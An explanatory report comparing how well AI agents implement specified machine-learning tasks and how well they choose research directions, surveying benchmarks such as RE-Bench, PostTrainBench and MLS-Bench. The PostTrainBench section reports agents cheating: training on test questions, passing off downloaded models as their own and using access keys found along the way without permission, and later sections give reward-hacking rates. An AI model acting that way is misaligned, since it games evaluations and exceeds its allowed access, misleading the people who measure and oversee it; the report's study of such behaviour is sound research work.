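# How well AI agents carry out specified machine-learning tasks and how well they choose research directions

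## What carrying out research and choosing its direction involve

Machine-learning research studies how to build computer programs that learn from data, including the language models behind chatbots. Most of it is experimental. A researcher has an idea for a better way to train or test a model, writes code to try it, runs the code on expensive processors and decides what the results show. AI systems now do much of the work of writing and running the code. Many researchers think these systems are still worse at deciding what to study, which approach to try and when there is enough evidence, though others dispute how much of that gap is real and how much comes from how people measure it.

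### Agents and scaffolds

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it answers one prompt and stops. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, run it and act on the results. If someone asks an agent why a training script crashes, the model writes a command to open the error log. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the log to the text the model reads next. The model then proposes a change to the code, and the software applies it and reruns the script. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out.

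That software is usually called a scaffold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word for an agent's tools, such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, together with the code that connects them to the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" more narrowly, for the model's instructions, tool descriptions and memory, and "harness" for the part that calls the model, carries out its tool requests and determines when to stop. The broader sense of scaffold covers both. The same model can behave very differently with other prompts, tools or memory, so a test result reflects both the model and the scaffold, and a poor result may be due to either.

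### One small project from start to finish

In an invented example, a doctoral student has a script that trains a small language model on one graphics processor (GPU), and each run takes about ten hours. She has two months free and could work on any of several problems. The model handles rare facts badly, its training sometimes collapses for no evident reason, and each run is slow. She chooses to work on speed, because every other experiment in her group has to wait for a run to finish. This is direction choice, which means deciding which question or problem to work on. She can't compute at this point whether her choice is right. If the group gets a faster processor in the spring, her two months of work will have been of little use.

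She also has to decide what "faster" means, because a method can take fewer hours without using less training text, or the reverse. She chooses the number of hours the script takes to bring the model's prediction error on unseen text down to a fixed level.

The next step is approach choice, in which she picks a method to try on her question. She could change the rule that adjusts the model after each batch of text, use less precise arithmetic, or train the model on short passages before long ones. A model of this kind compares each word with the others in its passage, so part of the computation grows with the square of the passage length. Starting with short passages looks like an easy way to save computation, so she tries that first.

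Then she has to design an experiment. If she only shortened the passages, each batch would also contain less text, and she could not tell which of the two changes had made the difference. So she adds more passages to each batch to keep the amount of text constant. She also runs the unchanged script three times, with a different random starting point each time, to learn how much the running time varies by chance. The runs take 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 hours.

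Implementation is writing, debugging and running the code for an experiment. She rewrites the part of the script that loads the text, finds that it skips the last passage of every file, fixes that, starts the run and restarts it when the disk fills up. Implementation may well take more working hours than any other part of the project, and it is the part she could most easily hand to someone else with a page of instructions.

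The new version finishes in 9.7 hours, which beats all three of the old runs, but by less than those runs differ from one another. Two repeats take 9.9 and 10.1 hours, bringing the new average to 9.9, and the gain is now too small to tell from chance. More interestingly, the log shows that the error fell much faster than before while the passages were short, and that this advantage disappeared once they grew. Perhaps the switch to longer passages came too late, or perhaps the model learns only easy things from short passages, which it would have learned quickly anyway. Interpreting results in this way is the other half of experiment design, because what a result shows depends on which explanations the test could rule out.

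She must now decide whether to stop or continue. Trying an earlier switch would take one more ten-hour run, a proper search over schedules would take perhaps a week, and she still has the other methods to try. Kanke (2026) writes in *rTaste* that researchers often make this decision by testing a direction with a small, cheap experiment and using the result to judge whether a larger study is worth the money. Kanke adds that the outcome must not be obvious in advance and that the researcher's expectation about it must be accurate enough to act on.

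Real projects return to these stages many times, and at a large company each stage involves many jobs. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides research at a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI's staff rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the work with little or no human involvement. The category for running systems, for example, includes monitoring training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of processors healthy and keeping public services up. The ratings are the staff's judgment, but the list of tasks makes it easier to see which parts of the job a given test leaves out. To illustrate the gap, Epoch AI contrasts adjusting one small model with coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

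### What people mean by research taste

Researchers call good judgment in choosing directions, choosing approaches and designing experiments "research taste". They often divide it into strategic taste, which is judging which problem deserves the effort, and tactical taste, which is judging how to attack it. The student used strategic taste in deciding to work on speed, and tactical taste in trying short passages, repeating the unchanged run and distrusting the 9.7. People tend to acquire tactical taste sooner, because they find out within days that an experiment was muddled but may take months to find out that a problem was badly chosen.

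Published definitions of research taste differ in how much of this they cover. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but its benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) supplies the problem and so measures only design and interpretation. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a researcher's choice of reading, problems and methods, but not the interpretation of finished experiments. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives interpretation a prominent place, listing picking the problems that matter, judging which results to believe and seeing when a method leads nowhere. Kanke stresses timing, defining taste as the judgment of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. *Eliciting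 Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) has the narrowest definition, reducing taste to one testable decision about which of two directions a project should take next, given its goal and its results so far.

These differences largely explain why the headline results seem to conflict. In the autumn of 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn reported that the best model they tested had more experimental taste than their human experts, while Zhong and colleagues reported that models reached only 18% of the human level in matching researchers' ideas. These results can both be true because the studies tested different things. Jaffe and Sherburn tested experiment design on problems they had chosen themselves. Zhong and colleagues tested how closely models' proposals resembled the papers that researchers in the same field went on to publish, and some of their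 models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, were small and cheap. The sources also disagree about where models are weak. Anthropic sees the weakness in the choice of goals. Zhong and colleagues found that models reached a field's directions far more readily than its concrete approaches, which would make choosing an approach the harder part.

### Specified tasks, open-ended research and the normalised score

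The student began with open-ended research, in which the researcher must find an answer and also decide what would count as one. Once she had written down what would count as success, she had a specified task, one whose goal and scoring rule are set before the work starts. Trehan and Chopra describe the difference as one of order, because in open-ended research someone has to choose a direction before there is any objective to check it against.

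A specified task can be very detailed and still leave a lot to judgment. In an example from Jaffe and Sherburn, the researcher must select 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The task specifies the model's design, the training script, the scoring formula, a budget of 40 GPU hours and rules as detailed as which spaces may be deleted. The researcher must still work out which documents make a model better, which takes a good deal of tactical taste. The task doesn't require strategic taste, because someone else has already decided that the problem is worth 40 GPU hours.

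Anthropic gives every new Claude model a test that closely resembles the student's project. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The test doesn't require Claude to decide whether faster training code is what the company needs most.

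Many writers use "open-ended" more loosely than this report does. Jaffe and Sherburn apply it to their tasks, all of which have a score. Anthropic applies it to a project in which agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule. Both are specified tasks in the sense above that leave the choice of approach open.

Scores on different tasks come in different units, such as hours, error rates or percentages, so researchers often rescale them. A normalised score sets a simple starting solution at 0 and a chosen human result at 1 (some studies use 100):

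normalised score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (human result − starting result)

Suppose the student's script takes 10 hours, an expert gets it down to 6, and an agent gets it down to 7. The agent's score is (7 − 10) ÷ (6 − 10), or 0.75, because it has made three quarters of the expert's improvement. At 8 hours it would score 0.5, and at 5 hours it would score 1.25.

The score depends heavily on whose result is set as 1. If the expert had got no lower than 8 hours, the agent's 7 would score 1.5 instead of 0.75. Jaffe and Sherburn use the best attempt among at least two experts on each task, which is a stricter standard than the average expert's result. Equal gains in score may also take unequal effort, because the last half hour of savings is usually the hardest to find. Because the agent and expert start from the same instruction, even a score of 1.25 is no evidence of how well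 the agent chooses research directions.

### Three claims about agents' judgment

People who say that agents lack research taste may mean that agents choose research directions poorly in absolute terms, that they choose less well than they implement (relative to human experts at each), or that their choosing improves more slowly than their implementing. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, if agents went from 0.2 to 0.8 of the expert level at choosing over a year, and from 0.9 to 1.1 at implementing, they would still choose less well than they implement, but their choosing would have improved faster.

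Showing that agents choose poorly in absolute terms requires a standard for a good choice that does not depend on who made it. The most direct way to get one is to carry out the rejected options as well. If the student's colleague had tried the other update rule and cut training to 7 hours, short passages would look like a poor first pick, but nobody can know this without running it. In Kanke's study, a separate agent attempted every experiment that the tested agents had proposed, including those they ranked last. This takes a lot of resources, so many studies rely on expert opinion instead, and experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. The researchers' estimated agreement was 53% at first. It rose to 68% after they discussed their differences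 in pairs, counting only judgments they felt strongly about, and to 77% on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in ratings. A model that disagrees with one expert may therefore have chosen badly, or may differ from that expert only as other experts would.

Anthropic says that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing goals. Weak choices by agents are not enough to establish this gap, because experts also spend months on ideas that fail. Testing for it requires giving agents and experts both kinds of work, with the same information and budget, and measuring each kind separately, because a good idea in badly written code looks like a bad idea. The human choices must also be a fair sample. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions and asked whether a model could suggest a better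 next step than the researcher had taken. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time, but Anthropic notes that the comparison is not like for like, because it had picked moments when the researcher was about to take a detour.

Comparing how fast models improve at choosing research directions and at implementing them requires giving successive models the same tests of each skill and scoring both skills in comparable units. The choice of units can change the result. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, models' skill has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 if measured by the computing time needed to reach a given score, but every 14.6 months over the whole period if measured by the final score alone. Choosing may plausibly lag because developers can train a model on code that passes or fails its checks within minutes, while the choice of a problem has no such quick check. Anthropic suggests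 that AI systems may still acquire taste in choosing problems, as they have other abilities they once lacked, but concedes that it is unclear whether present training methods can produce it.

The distinction between the level of AI research taste and its rate of improvement matters for forecasting. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes a quantitative model of AI progress and defines taste as setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model has separate inputs for the level of AI taste on the day coding becomes fully automated and for the speed at which taste improves. A low level on that day delays the point at which AI can replace human researchers altogether. The speed of improvement has a larger effect, because it helps determine whether better taste alone, without more computing power, could make each doubling of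 AI capability come sooner than the last.

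## Benchmarks that set the goal and score the result

Most of the evidence that agents are good at machine-learning research comes from specified tasks with automatic scoring. Such tests are easy to repeat and leave little doubt about who did better.

### How a scored benchmark works

MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. In a typical competition, entrants receive several thousand labelled photographs, train a model on them and submit the model's predictions for a new set of photographs. The organisers withhold the labels for this second set, called the hidden test set, because entrants who could see them might copy them or keep adjusting the model until it fit only those photographs.

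Many benchmarks also supply starting code that already runs, and the result of that code is usually set as zero on the normalised scale. Limits on time and computing power keep the comparison fair, because most training methods do better with more of both.

"Human level" means something different on almost every benchmark. MLE-bench places agents on the leaderboard of the people who entered the original competition. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, has an expert-written solution for each task and results from experts who worked under a time limit. Other tests compare agents with a company's released model or a hand-built research agent.

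### One RE-Bench task, step by step

In the RE-Bench task Optimise LLM Foundry, the agent receives a script that fine-tunes a language model, or trains an existing model further on new data. The script takes 300 seconds, and the agent must make it run faster without changing what it does.

A sensible agent first runs the script and measures how long each part takes. The script might prepare the same text twice, or the processor might sit idle while it waits for data. The agent changes one part, runs the script again, checks that the output is still correct and keeps the change if the time has dropped. Then it looks for the next delay. The agent has to decide for itself which part to work on, and a poor guess can use up much of the session.

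Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company turns such sessions into a score. The company leaves out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. On the others, it models an agent that has 32 hours, divided into 16 two-hour attempts, and counts the best attempt. To estimate this score and how much it depends on luck, it runs 24 attempts and repeatedly draws random sets of 16 from them. An agent with a 10% chance of matching the expert on any one attempt has about an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16. Taking the best attempt is reasonable when the agent can time the script itself and knows which version is fastest. On a task where the agent can't see its score, Google DeepMind averages the attempts instead.

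Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. The size of the model's lead depends on how it is calculated. The normalised score divides the 253 seconds the model saved by the 206 the human solution saved, which gives 1.23. If every halving of the running time counts equally, the result is 1.6. Google DeepMind describes the result as double the human baseline, which matches the ratio of the two running times.

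### What happened as agents got more time

Wijk and colleagues introduced RE-Bench in 2024 and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. With two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

Experts spent much of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code, whereas agents started editing within minutes. After that, the experts kept finding improvements and the agents mostly stopped. The agents may be worse at designing experiments, since the experts seem to have learned more from each result, or they may lose track of their earlier work in a long session. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because either problem would produce the same curve.

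On MLE-bench in the same year, OpenAI's model o1-preview scored well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. With eight attempts at each competition, the share rose to 34.1%. The model ran in AIDE, a scaffold that keeps a tree of candidate programs and repeatedly picks one to repair or improve.

RE-Bench scores have since passed the human solution, a fixed one for each task that is scored as 1. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, and in February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 1.27 in a mode that spends longer on reasoning. This doesn't quite reverse the 2024 result, because experts given 32 hours might also score above 1. But it does show that agents no longer need a short time limit to score well.

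Google DeepMind nevertheless placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold for machine-learning research, the score at which it would begin to suspect that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. At one such level, a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. The threshold must therefore lie well above the human solution. This makes sense because RE-Bench covers a narrow part of what researchers do. A model that does badly on it is unlikely to speed up AI research much, but one that does well may still be unable to do the rest of the job.

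### PostTrainBench and the freedom to choose a method

Agents have more to decide in *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Post-training is the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* gave each agent a small untuned model, one processor for ten hours, internet access and the name of a benchmark on which to improve the model. It supplied no training data or starting code. There were 28 combinations of four models and seven target benchmarks, which covered mathematics, coding, science, medical advice, creative writing and the use of software tools.

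The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the small models' weighted average from 7.5% without training to 23.2%. The versions tuned by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. A benchmark has less weight the larger the gap between the untuned and developer-tuned models' scores, so the average converts directly into a normalised score, which is 0.36 for Opus 4.6. About a third of the agent's gain came from a single benchmark, which requires models to write correct calls to software functions. The small models' score on it rose from 1.5% to 75.9%.

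The untuned models already averaged 18.1% when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training. So part of the agents' gain in ten hours evidently came from teaching the models the expected form of an answer. Still, the agents' scores were improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%.

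One run shows what goes into such a score. Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a model better at writing short Python programs. It found a suitable data set online, wrote a training script and added a filter to remove any test problems from the data. It then began training on about 203,000 examples, but hit a time limit after nearly six hours, with training 38% complete and an estimated nine hours to go. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training, but the test program crashed. It traced the crash to a missing configuration file, fetched it and measured a score of 28.7%. A final training run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%.

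The agent debugged quickly and competently, but it started a run that could not finish in the time available, which a short trial would have revealed. This mistake in experiment design probably lowered the final score more than any error in the code.

Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a downloaded finished model as their own, or using access keys they had come across to generate training data without permission. Researchers call raising a score by means that defeat its purpose reward hacking. Hiding the test set is hard when the questions are already on the internet. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for test data in the training set and for substituted models, and gave any run it caught the score of the untuned model.

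In a few cases agents beat the official models without cheating. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's tuned version. But the agent trained the model only for that task, whereas Google tuned its version for general use. Rank and colleagues conclude that agents can do focused post-training but do not match the broad post-training that expert teams carry out.

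The scaffold (the software around the model) made a large difference to some models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one, while Opus 4.5 did equally well in its own scaffold and the open-source one. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that raised PostTrainBench results by organising the agent's work more tightly. DataMaster keeps a tree of the data-preparation methods already tried and a record of what the agent learned from them. AutoTrainess has the agent plan, prepare data, train and evaluate in separate steps. So at least some of the shortfall came from how the agents organised their search, and people could reduce it by writing better scaffolds.

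### Letting agents run hundreds of trials

An agent that can test many ideas doesn't have to be right very often. In 2026 several groups used this by leaving agents to improve one number over many trials. The simplest version is Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working in a short loop on the training code of a small language model, with a program scoring every trial. Karpathy had fixed the starting code and the measure to improve, which was training error or efficiency. Each change is judged by that measure, so the natural comparison is with the code before the change.

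The company Prime Intellect applied the method on a larger scale to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time. The contest fixed the goal and the scoring, and the agents searched through training configurations. Prime Intellect reported that the agents beat the contest's human baseline, and Kirgis and colleagues count this as a case of agents outdoing experts. Speedrun baselines are hard to beat because many people have already removed the obvious waste from the code.

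Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, kept a detailed log of a similar loop. They fixed the starting code, the files agents could edit, the metric, the limits and a set of specialist roles, such as one agent for the model's design and another for its training data. Nobody intervened after launch. The agents ran 1,197 trials on three tasks, and 45 improved on the best result so far.

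The agents' gains depended heavily on the quality of the starting code. On Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, they started from a leading public entry and reduced its error by 0.81% in 900 trials. On nanochat, Karpathy's small-scale kit for training a chatbot, they started from the standard code and raised the score by 38.7% in 200 trials. On the third task, training an image classifier as fast as possible, they cut training time by 4.59% in 97 trials.

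Much of the nanochat gain came from two connected steps. One agent replaced a slow routine that was holding up training with a faster one. Later agents read about this in the shared log and used the time saved to train on more text. Reading the log seems to help in general. In a control run on Parameter Golf, agents without access to earlier results found 3 improvements in 200 trials, while the specialists who could read them found 16. Each setup was run only once, so the exact numbers may be partly due to chance, but the difference suggests that the agents were learning from their experiments rather than making random changes.

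Ning and colleagues say that the agents combined and transferred known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. By a strict count, 13.1% of the trials concerned the model's architecture. Few human researchers would propose anything as new as the Transformer either, and a contest with a ten-minute training limit is unlikely to produce such an idea.

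### AIDE², which rewrites a research agent

The company Weco AI, which makes AIDE, had an agent improve the code of a research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a set of tasks, each with a fixed budget in dollars, and sees a public score as it works. In the outer loop, another agent reads how earlier versions of the research agent did on private data and proposes a rewrite of its code. If the new version gets a better private grade than the best so far, it becomes the one to edit next.

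The company's researchers had chosen the tasks, the budgets, the language models and the rule for accepting a rewrite. Only the scaffold around the language models changed. In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which the system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. In two repeat runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues compared this result with the company's own research agent, the product of two years of human work, which scored 0.749 on the same tasks. About three fifths of the gain therefore only brought the agent from a deliberately simplified start up to the level of the human-built one. The rest could be partly luck, since the highest of a hundred noisy grades tends to overstate an agent's true performance. To check this, the team ran the final agent on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection, including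 22 competitions from MLE-bench and a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the original set. It matched or beat the human-built agent on all four, although an earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final agent on two of them.

On a separate set of tasks, the final version also had a lower rate of reward hacking (32%) than the simplified agent at the start (55%) or the human-built one (39%). Nobody had selected for this directly, but the private grading gave an advantage to agents whose gains were real.

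The term "recursive" needs some care here because the human-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites, and it was improving another agent rather than itself. When Srikanth and colleagues later gave one of the discovered agents the job of writing rewrites, it also produced some that passed the test. The results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to tell whether it did the job better than the human-built agent.

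The AIDE² result most relevant to research taste is that the rewrites changed how the agent chooses and manages its work. The original agent always continued from its highest-scoring program. Accepted rewrites included a new rule for choosing what to work on next and new ways of compressing and managing the record of earlier work. These changes involve approach choice and experiment design, and the agent got better at both because someone had found a way to score them.

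### What a high score is evidence of

In all these tests, a person has already chosen the research direction, so even a high score is no evidence of how an agent would choose one. Kirgis and colleagues add that an agent can't do some parts of research by hill-climbing (making changes and keeping those that raise a score). Their examples are choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising that an approach has failed and starting again.

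That last example is partly present in scored benchmarks. Opus 4.5 had to abandon its first training run and find a less demanding approach, and the agents on nanochat had to decide how to use the time they had saved. Agents on PostTrainBench choose their own data, their training method and how to divide ten hours between experiments. A high score there is evidence of some tactical taste as well as skill in implementation, so describing such benchmarks as tests of coding alone gives the agents too little credit.

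How much a score shows about judgment depends on the number of trials. A student with two months and ten-hour runs has to choose well, because she has time for few mistakes. An agent with 900 short runs can find the same improvement by trying most of the plausible changes. If both reach the same score, the student has shown better judgment, though the agent may still be the better investment. The agent's advantage from running many trials shrinks as experiments take more time and compute, so success on small models with ten-minute runs is weak evidence about research in which a single run takes weeks.

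A low score is just as hard to interpret, because it can come from a bad method or from a bug in the implementation of a good one. To tell which, evaluators have to give the agent the method in some runs and withhold it in others, as one benchmark built on the NanoGPT speedrun does with its hints.

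## Open research problems with a score, with and without a supplied idea

An agent can do well on MLE-bench or RE-Bench by applying known methods carefully. Several other benchmarks are also scored automatically, but they use problems where researchers have already worked hard to get the best results from known methods, so a high score should require a new method. People still choose the question, so these benchmarks measure how well an agent chooses an approach, designs experiments and implements them, all together, but not how well it chooses a research direction. In some of these benchmarks, evaluators give the agent a good idea in some runs to find out whether its ideas or its code limit its score.

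### Seven conference competitions

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) collects seven competitions that machine-learning conferences held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks were to merge several language models into one, recover the hidden phrase that makes a sabotaged model misbehave, make an image model forget some of its training data, predict rainfall from satellite data, find actions in video, recommend products, and learn new kinds of image from a few examples. The benchmark leaves out competitions that an entrant could win with a standard method or by trying many settings.

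The agent receives a description of the problem and working code for a simple method. It can edit only the folder that holds the method, and it tests its changes on development data. The benchmark software then takes the version that did best there, runs it on hidden test data and scales the score so that the simple method gets 0 and the winning human entry gets 100.

Matching the winning entry is much harder than earning a Kaggle medal. Each agent made eight attempts at every competition, usually limited to 50 steps and five hours, and only the best attempt counted.

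The best agent, which used an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, averaged 9.3, meaning it closed 9.3% of the gap between the simple method and the top human entry. Most of that came from rainfall prediction, where it scored 43.1. Its average on the other six tasks was 3.7. Zhang and colleagues think agents did well on rainfall because suitable solutions using U-Net, a standard image-processing network, are easy to find online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best or joint best score on four of the seven tasks, but its score of −94.7 on making a model forget pulled its average down to −5.2.

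These scores may also partly reflect luck. Inspect Evals' *MLRC-Bench*, a version of the benchmark in a public collection of AI tests, reports new GPT-4o runs. The model's best results on six tasks ranged from −3.4 to 2.0, whereas its scores in the original study ranged from −18.0 to 47.5. The evaluator could not run the rainfall task because its data were unavailable. The evaluator suggests that some of the original best-of-eight results came from a single lucky attempt.

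The public results seem to include few newer models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench*, a page in a database of test results, covers seven agents, the same number that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025. The evidence on 2026 models comes from other benchmarks.

### Published problems with the solution removed

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) contains tasks built from five papers that conferences highlighted in 2025. Each task keeps the paper's data, scoring code and rival methods but leaves out the paper's own method, and the agent has to beat the rivals. In one task, the agent has to teach an image model new classes without letting it forget the old ones. The agent could search the web, but a filter blocked pages about the original papers. GPT-5 had three runs on each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run.

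GPT-5 beat the strongest supplied method in one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the subtasks on average. In the successful run, the task was to explain a model's predictions from time series. GPT-5 scored 0.589 on one measure, compared with 0.463 for the paper's own method, and 0.525 on the other, compared with 0.602. Averaging the two relative differences puts GPT-5 about 7% ahead of the paper's method.

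The ratios that Garikaparthi and colleagues report, which divide the agent's result by the original paper's, make the other runs look better than they were. GPT-5's best run on learning new classes reached 80.4% accuracy and the original paper's method reached 88.0%, a ratio of 0.91. But the strongest supplied method already reached 86.8%. On a scale where that method scores 0 and the original paper's scores 1, the agent scores about −5.

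Garikaparthi and colleagues found problems in how agents chose approaches and ran experiments. In more than 20 runs on a task that involved learning new classes, every agent combined small trainable add-ons to the model with a penalty for changing whatever mattered to earlier classes. The methods had different names but were minor variations on one idea, which was often visible in the supplied code. In another task, an agent sent more than 55 messages to check on a training job without noticing that the log had stopped changing. Results levelled off after about nine hours, and another 12 hours and $10 didn't improve the best runs.

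Agents have succeeded more often than one time in 15 on another such test, FrontisAI's *NatureBench*. It gives coding agents 90 scientific machine-learning tasks from papers in Nature-family journals, with four hours per task and no web search. The top rate for matching or beating the published result was 47.8%, and the top rate for beating it by more than 10% was 17.8%. The tasks and agents differ from those in ResearchGym, so the difference between the two sets of figures doesn't measure progress over time.

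### MLS-Bench and the attempt to isolate the method

Agents can raise a score without finding a better method, for instance by making the model larger. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this. Each of its 140 tasks, spread over 12 areas of machine learning, lets the agent change one component, such as the rule that adjusts the model during training, and freezes the rest of the code. Where the component affects model size, the software rejects models above a fixed limit. The agent can read the code of at least three strong human methods and must develop a better one.

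A new method must also work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. Lyu and colleagues combine the scores from these settings with a geometric mean, so a very low score in one setting greatly lowers the result. Scores of 60, 60 and 1 have a geometric mean of about 15 and an ordinary average of about 40.

On each measure the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. If the measure has no natural upper limit, the formula is equivalent to

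score = 100 × (2 ÷ (1 + 3^(−r)) − 1)

where r is the normalised score with the worst human method at 0 and the best at 1. An agent that gets halfway from the worst to the best (r = 0.5) scores 27, and one that doubles the best method's lead (r = 2) scores 80. Each further gain adds less, so a single large success can't dominate the average as rainfall did in MLRC-Bench.

The best human methods averaged 42.6 rather than 50, mainly because no single method wins on every measure in every setting. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models on the full benchmark, scored 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 with up to three tests. It beat the human average in robotics and optimisation, but was far behind in research on making models robust and private (27.6 compared with 45.6). The comparison is hard on the agents, because three tests are very few and the human methods are the best to come out of a long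 published search by many teams. Still, it shows that the agents couldn't reliably improve on a good method just by reading its code.

Lyu and colleagues also asked the agents to tune existing methods instead of inventing new ones. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored higher when tuning, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well either way. Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had seen. New components were rare and usually came without an explanation of why they should help.

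The most direct test of experiment design used five tasks on training language models. Normally an agent could test its method in three full runs of a model with 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Lyu and colleagues replaced the first two runs with an equal amount of computing that the agent could divide among as many as 20 tests, on models as small as 51 million parameters. This should help a good researcher, who can use small models to discard bad ideas before the final run. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the computing available for these tests. Opus 4.6 used a lot of it and did worse. Five tasks are a small sample, but poor coding probably doesn't explain the result, since the agents had already shown that they could implement their methods on the same tasks.

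Scores rose quickly during 2026. *Kimi K3*, the model card for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports July results on MLS-Bench-Lite, a subset of 30 tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 35.5, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 42.8, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.2, Kimi K3 scored 48.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 49.9. In November, the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) listed MLS-Bench scores of about 40 to 50 for a range of models. Although the models ran in different scaffolds and the human average on the smaller set may not be 42.6, the best models had probably roughly matched the best human methods by the middle of the year. The large gap that Lyu and colleagues reported in May was measured on an earlier generation of models.

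### New methods that don't win

A method can be new but perform poorly. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured novelty and performance separately on ten of the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. GPT-5, in the AIDE scaffold, had eight runs at each competition and could complete up to ten solutions per run. Each competition had between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions, and a program found the ones most similar to each of GPT-5's solutions. GPT-5 then rated how far its solution departed from them, on a scale from 0 to 4.

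The agent's solutions averaged 1.42 for novelty, compared with 0.74 for human solutions of gold-medal standard, but only 21.25% of its runs earned any medal. Bhushan and colleagues also scored solutions written for a completely different competition, which averaged 2.39 for novelty, so the agent's solutions weren't just irrelevant to the problem.

The comparison with gold medallists is less impressive than it looks, because the human solutions were written after the competitions had closed, when their writers could study everything that had worked. They had good reason to reuse the winning methods, which would lower their novelty scores. The people who found those methods during the competitions may have been much more inventive. Bhushan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between GPT-5's ratings and human ratings, but those ratings were for a related question, how far a solution departed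 from the agent's own earlier attempts.

The agents' behaviour after a disappointing result is more direct evidence of their research taste. Bhushan and colleagues examined 92 solutions that ranked in the top fifth for novelty and the bottom fifth for performance. In 87% of cases the agent kept refining the same approach, and the median change in performance was zero. In one run, where the task was to recognise diseases from photographs of cassava leaves, GPT-5 found an unusual approach early and then got the same accuracy six times in a row. Deciding when to give up on an approach is part of experiment design, and here the agent had enough information to stop.

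Novelty also poorly predicts whether a method will work. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 rate how innovative the solutions on MLRC-Bench were, and found a correlation of −0.06 between those ratings and the solutions' measured performance.

### The logic of supplying a plan

Evaluators who supply an idea usually pick one that has already worked for someone else. Garikaparthi and colleagues take a substantial improvement in results to mean that the agent's choice of hypothesis was holding it back, and little change to mean that the obstacle was execution, which for them includes engineering, debugging and careful evaluation.

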